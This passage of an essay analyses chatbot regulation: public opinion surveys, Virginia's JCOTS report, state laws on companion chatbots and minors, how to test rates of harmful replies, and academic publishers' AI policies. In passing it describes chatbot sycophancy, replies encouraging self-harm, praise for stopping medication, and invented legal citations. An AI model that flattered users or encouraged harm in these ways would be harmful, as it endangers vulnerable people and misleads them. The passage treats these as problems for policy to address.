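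People may plausibly want regulation because they worry about privacy, children and jobs. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy, 61% children's safety online and 58% employment. The privacy figure was almost the same among non-users, light users and heavy users. People can have these worries without a theory of how chatbots write. A tenant, for example, can object to a company keeping a sentence about depression without having a view on whether the chatbot learns from it.

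### Would experts' knowledge change the public's mind?

If a legal demand comes from misunderstanding AI, we would expect most people who build AI to reject it. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared the views of 212 members of the public with those of 76 AI researchers and developers. (Lin here is the computer scientist Chenghua Lin, not the psychologist who proposed the four distinctions.) They asked both groups whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent".

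Among the public, 90% said no and 4% said yes, compared with 64% and 31% of practitioners. Even if knowledge explained the entire gap, a public as well informed as the practitioners would still oppose the practice by about two to one.

Knowledge probably explains only part of it. Practitioners also benefit from access to data, as Loakman and Lin point out, while members of the public may have their work used without payment. About 30% of the public sample worked in technology outside AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from other people's. Belief in machine minds does not seem to explain it either, since the public was more sceptical than practitioners that AI can think or be conscious.

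The sample is too unusual to give reliable percentages for either group. Loakman and Lin recruited people in 2025 through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site, and most were European. They conclude that the public needs to be better informed and that practitioners need to engage more with people outside the industry. The results on this question support the second recommendation more than the first, because most practitioners already agreed with the public.

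### The theories behind chatbot laws

Legislators also need some idea of what chatbots do. According to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), legislators in more than 30 American states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July. Ten of the laws contained specific provisions for minors. Legislators focused on minors partly because a White House executive order discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but made an exception for child safety.

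JCOTS wrote the report after Virginia's legislature considered two chatbot bills and enacted neither. It explains sycophancy partly with a version of the attention theory, claiming that RLHF "optimizes for engagement" by using empathetic language. But a company can use RLHF without measuring engagement. JCOTS is more careful elsewhere, acknowledging that there is little evidence of a general causal link between design features and emotional harm, and that a feature can cause harm even if nobody intended it to.

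New York's 2025 law on AI companions requires a notice that the user is talking to a machine, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's law of the same year requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human and should take a break. Virginia's Senate bill would have required a permanent notice, plus a pop-up at login and every 30 minutes.

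Repeated reminders make most sense if users forget that a chatbot is software. The Searchlight survey suggests that few people believe a human writes the replies. A person can also know that a companion is a program and still feel understood by it, so reminders may do little to reduce attachment. A notice does have a narrower use, even for users who remember that a chatbot is software. Both Virginia bills would have required one when a chatbot gave regulated advice, which would help someone whose chatbot had claimed to be a licensed counsellor.

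Virginia's House bill would have prohibited companies from training a chatbot on a minor's messages without a parent's written consent. The theory behind the bill, that companies train on chats, is accurate. But a 15-year-old's message about an eating disorder could be kept out of training and still remain in the company's logs or in saved memory. A parent who thinks a chatbot learns as it talks might refuse consent and assume that the chatbot will forget the message.

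Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots bars companies, with some exceptions, from selling users' messages or sharing them with third parties. The ban works regardless of what people believe about training or memory, because it regulates what the company does with those messages.

The House bill would also have banned companion chatbots for minors if they were capable of behavior such as encouraging self-harm or "prioritizing mirroring over user safety". The mirror theory is partly right, but no setting inside a chatbot ranks mirroring against safety, so an inspector would have to infer the ranking from the chatbot's replies.

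The word "capable" causes more trouble, because it suits a chatbot that follows a script. An inspector could read every line of a script and certify that none encourages self-harm, but nobody can check every reply a language model might write. If one in a million replies encourages self-harm and the chatbot sends minors 20 million replies a month, it will send 20 such replies a month on average, so it is capable of encouraging self-harm. Read literally, the bill could ban almost every companion chatbot, including the safest.

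A limit on how often harmful replies occur would fit the technology better, and regulators could test it. If testers see no harmful reply in n independent attempts, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 attempts without a harmful reply, and the attempts would have to resemble what teenagers write.

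The House bill covered chatbots that simulate a lasting human-like relationship, for example by remembering past conversations and asking unprompted personal questions. The Senate bill covered conversational chatbots more generally, if the operator had at least 500,000 monthly users. JCOTS cites a 2025 British survey of teenage users in which the most popular "companion" was ChatGPT, at 78%. Many people assume that companions are a separate kind of product. A law based on that assumption would cover only products sold as companions and miss much of the use that worries legislators, even if they understood the harm well.

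### Misconceptions in publishers' rules

Lin argues that some of the rules academic publishers have written about AI contain the same misconceptions as everyday talk. The table compares his objections with the wording he quotes, as it stood on 1 April 2026. SAGE is a publisher, and the APS and APA are American psychology associations that publish journals.

| Policy wording | Lin's objection | Does the wording support it? |
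| --- | --- | --- |
| APS: models can write text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible" | It treats models as mere producers of text and ignores tools and checking | Mostly not. Models can do this, and the policy does not claim that they always do |
| APS: some models train only on older text "and therefore present an incomplete picture" | A system with search can find newer material | Yes. "Therefore" leaves out search. SAGE's similar warning is more hedged |
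| SAGE: models could reproduce "significant text chunks" without citation | It encourages the idea that models copy from a store of text | Only in emphasis. The risk is real, though uncredited paraphrase may be more common |
| APA: the organisation running the AI "will likely have access to" what people enter | It ignores differences in how products store data | Mostly not. "Likely" allows for exceptions, and the warning is sound for ordinary chatbots |
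| SAGE and APS: models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking" | It treats a disputed claim about minds as a fact | Yes. The claim has no qualification and names no task that anyone could test |

Lin is most persuasive about the last example. An editor who relied on the policy's wording might not expect AlphaEvolve's new solutions to mathematical problems. Lin's objection to the APA's warning is much weaker. A researcher about to paste a confidential manuscript into a chatbot first needs to know that the company may be able to read it. The details of weights, context and logs are less urgent.

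Correcting the rules' wording might not make them work better. Lin cites an analysis which found that about 70% of journals had adopted AI policies, most of which required authors to disclose their use of AI. AI-assisted writing kept increasing anyway, few authors disclosed it, and it was not detectably less common in journals with policies than in those without. A disclosure rule doesn't depend on a theory of how language models work, so misconceptions about them probably aren't why these policies failed. Editors usually cannot tell when an author has left out a disclosure.

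### Rules that do not need the right cause

Legislators can reasonably reply that they do not have to explain a harm before acting on it. JCOTS makes this argument by comparing chatbots with social media, whose effects on young people's mental health researchers still disagree about after years of study. It cites evidence given to the British government that documented harm to individuals has often been enough to force changes to unsafe products. JCOTS concludes that legislators should act now and review the results, while requiring companies to release the information that researchers lack.

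Courts already work this way in some cases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin discusses, a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. The customer did not have to show whether the error came from training, sampling or a bad search. After a lawyer's filing in *Mata v. Avianca* cited cases that AI had invented, some American courts began requiring lawyers to disclose any use of AI. Requiring lawyers to confirm that every cited case exists would address the problem more directly, and would also cover cases invented by a person.

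Rules about how chatbots handle crises can also be based on how well they respond. JCOTS describes a 2025 study in which researchers posed as adolescents in trouble and tested 25 chatbots. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and companion chatbots 22% of the time. A regulator could require companion chatbots to meet the higher standard without knowing why they do worse, since other chatbots already meet it. Virginia's Senate bill would have required companies to tell the state's attorney general within 15 days about deaths, suicide attempts and other serious incidents linked to a chatbot. Such a rule requires almost no assumptions about what caused an incident, and the reports would help investigators find the cause.

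The reply is much weaker when a rule bans a supposed cause instead of the harm. Suppose a state believed that chatbots flatter people because companies reward long conversations, and barred companies from using conversation length in training. A company could comply and still train on thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or release whichever version brought the most users back. The chatbot might still congratulate someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. A rule requiring chatbots to pass tests on such messages would apply whether the praise came from ratings, the system prompt or a saved memory.
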